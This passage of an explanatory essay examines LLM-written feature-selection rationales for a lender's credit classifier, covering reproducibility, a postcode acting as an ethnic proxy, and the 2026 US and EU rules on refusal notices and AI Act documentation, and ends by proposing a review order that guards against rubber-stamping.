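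The published account also leaves gaps that an auditor would want filled. Li and colleagues describe the score as relevance in one place and as confidence in another, though the reply format allows only one number. In one passage they say they exclude variables that twice score below 0.3, and in another they say they don't use a hard threshold. The twelve scores in their main table are all 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, so many of the 9,976 variables were probably tied at the cut-off, but they give no rule for breaking ties. An auditor therefore can't tell from a note why one variable was selected and another with the same score was not. The published lists also omit the 9,776 rejected variables.

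A more serious concern is that the outcome may include existing cases of diabetes. Li and colleagues write that 615 participants developed diabetes by the follow-up, but their table shows that 444 participants already had it at the start. If those participants are included, a variable about current medication could appear to predict diabetes simply by recording an existing diagnosis. An auditor could read all 200 notes without discovering this.

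### Rerunning the selection

Li and colleagues fixed the random seed for the LASSO, so a rerun with the same data and software should select the same 200 variables. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 0.3, which leaves some random variation, so a second run could produce different scores. A rerun becomes impossible if the provider withdraws the model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-3 variant used in LMPriors. The lender could reduce this risk by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy. Otherwise, the stored replies may be the only evidence of the original run.

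However, rerunning the LASSO also reproduces its mistakes. It would select the interviewer's ID every time, and an auditor would have to work out alone whether that variable belongs. Keeping the language model's log as well is easy, and a feature that only one method selects is a natural place to start an audit.

### A postcode admitted for a respectable reason

The lender keeps the postcode because its average score is above the cut-off, and files the reason that it reflects local economic conditions. Suppose its 1,000 borrowers live in two areas, and the classifier refuses loans at these rates:

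| | Area A | Area B | Both areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers from the ethnic majority | 540 | 160 | 700 |
| Borrowers from a minority | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Share refused | 10% | 30% | 18% |

The classifier doesn't receive anyone's ethnicity. Suppose it refuses both groups at the same rate within each area. It would still refuse 26% of minority borrowers (6 in area A and 72 in area B) and 14.6% of majority borrowers. The postcode acts as a proxy, a feature that carries information about a trait the lender left out.

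Three checks would help the lender find and assess the problem:

1. Predict ethnicity from the feature. Guessing "majority" in area A and "minority" in area B is right for 780 of the 1,000 borrowers, compared with 700 for guessing "majority" every time.
2. Retrain the classifier without the feature. If it then refuses 18% in both areas and in both groups, the gap disappears. If the AUC falls only from 0.80 to 0.79, the postcode was adding little accuracy at a high cost to minority borrowers.
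3. Test the stated reason. If the postcode matters because of local economic conditions, the local unemployment rate should predict default about as well. If it doesn't, the postcode probably carries other information that the rationale omits. The unemployment rate may itself be a proxy, so the lender should repeat the first two checks on it.

The rationale could pass all the earlier tests and still not reveal any of this. Local conditions affect repayment, the language model may have scored the postcode for that reason, and the classifier may treat poorer areas as riskier. The problem comes from where this lender's borrowers live, and a selector given only feature names has no information about that. The warning in the fifth reply is a good reason to run the checks, but it comes from general knowledge, so the lender can't use it to work out how large the gap is.

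The first two checks require data on ethnicity, which the lender may not have. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, allows companies to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions, companies must be unable to do this with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

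In the United States, federal regulators have become less likely to demand these checks. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the regulation no longer includes an "effects test", and the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a neutral-looking practice, such as using postcodes, that harms a protected group. NCLC's guide for consumer lawyers, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, says the rule took effect on 21 July and mentions a pending lawsuit in the District of Columbia. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had then ended its own disparate-impact enforcement. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of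 Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the plaintiffs' side, says two organisations filed another challenge to the CFPB's rule in Massachusetts on 29 October. A lender that drops its proxy checks now may need them again if either challenge succeeds.

### What the lender owes a refused borrower

Some legal duties concern a decision about one person, and others concern the design of the system. In December 2026, the main rules for a lender are these:

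| Rule | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B, reasons for refusal | One decision | In force |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | One automated decision | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | One decision that relies on a high-risk system | Applicable since 2 August 2026, but with doubtful effect so far |
| EU AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Design of a high-risk system | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |

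Regulation B requires US lenders to disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's official commentary requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes the 1976 legislative history, which gives a recent change of employment as an example of a useful reason. A lender can therefore cite a short time in the current job if it lowered the borrower's score. It can't cite take-home pay if the LASSO gave that feature no weight, even if the selector gave a sensible argument for including it.

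The commentary requires the lender to state the factors behind a refusal, but not to describe how or why they counted against the applicant. A selection rationale mostly offers the how and why, and it can't identify the factors behind a particular refusal. The April amendments seem not to have changed this duty, since the CFPB (2026) lists disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes as the subjects of its final rule, but not notices of refusal.

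The most relevant European ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, but the profiling had classed her as not creditworthy.

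The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the firm used, so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. If the firm believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

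For example, the lender could tell a refused borrower that the classifier put the risk of default at 36%, that it would have been 24% without the missed payment, and that the limit is 30%. These figures come from the trained classifier, so the selector's rationale can't provide them.

The right in this ruling covers decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court's earlier SCHUFA judgment held that these can include a credit score on which another company "draws strongly". A lender therefore can't assume that buying scores from another firm exempts it from the duty.

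Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect. It entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, even when a person makes the final decision, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. The July 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86, because obligations they don't address keep their original dates, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms.

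But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers most high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. A borrower refused credit in December 2026 therefore probably could not rely on Article 86, and the GDPR seems the safer basis for a request.

### Documenting the design

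Selection rationales fit better with the AI Act's technical documentation. Annex IV requires providers of high-risk systems to describe their key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions behind them. A lender that builds its own classifier would normally count as the provider, and the choice of input features is a design choice. Smaller firms can use a simplified form, an option that now extends to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

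The selector's text could serve as a first draft of this documentation but would not be enough by itself, because Article 11 requires the documentation to show that the system complies with the Act and to let authorities assess its compliance. For the postcode, a useful entry would include the stated reason, the refusal rates in both groups, the result of replacing the postcode with the unemployment rate, and the name of the person who decided to keep it. If a person rejected the selector's reason but kept the feature for a different one, the documentation should give the person's reason.

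The documentation is meant for authorities rather than borrowers. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain it through the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems. An equality body could then compare the respectable-sounding reason given for using the postcode with the refusal rates, if the lender recorded them.

### A claim to contest or a reason to stop looking

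Even a doubtful rationale can give a reviewer something to check. The lender could test the postcode against the unemployment rate because the rationale mentioned local economic conditions. It would not have thought of that comparison from a LASSO weight alone. According to the diabetes study's note on waist-to-hip ratio, central obesity predicts diabetes more strongly than body mass index alone, yet both variables have a score of 0.8. A reviewer can ask why the scores are equal and look up whether the claim is true.

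On the other hand, a file with a fluent reason for every feature looks complete, and people who see written reasons may follow wrong advice more often. Long files also discourage careful reading. Reading the notes on all 9,976 variables in the diabetes study at one minute each would take 166 hours, not counting the time to check their claims. A manager who has to sign off on such a file will probably skim it, so the signature will identify someone responsible without showing that anyone reviewed the choices.

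I think the lender should keep the rationales but change the order of the review. The reviewer would first see each feature's name, description and data checks, and record a provisional decision. The reviewer would then read the rationale and note whether and why it changed that decision. The lender could also track how often reviewers reject a feature. The audit in the diabetes study classed 70 of 200 selected variables as noise, so a reviewer who approves every entry on a list like that probably hasn't checked it.
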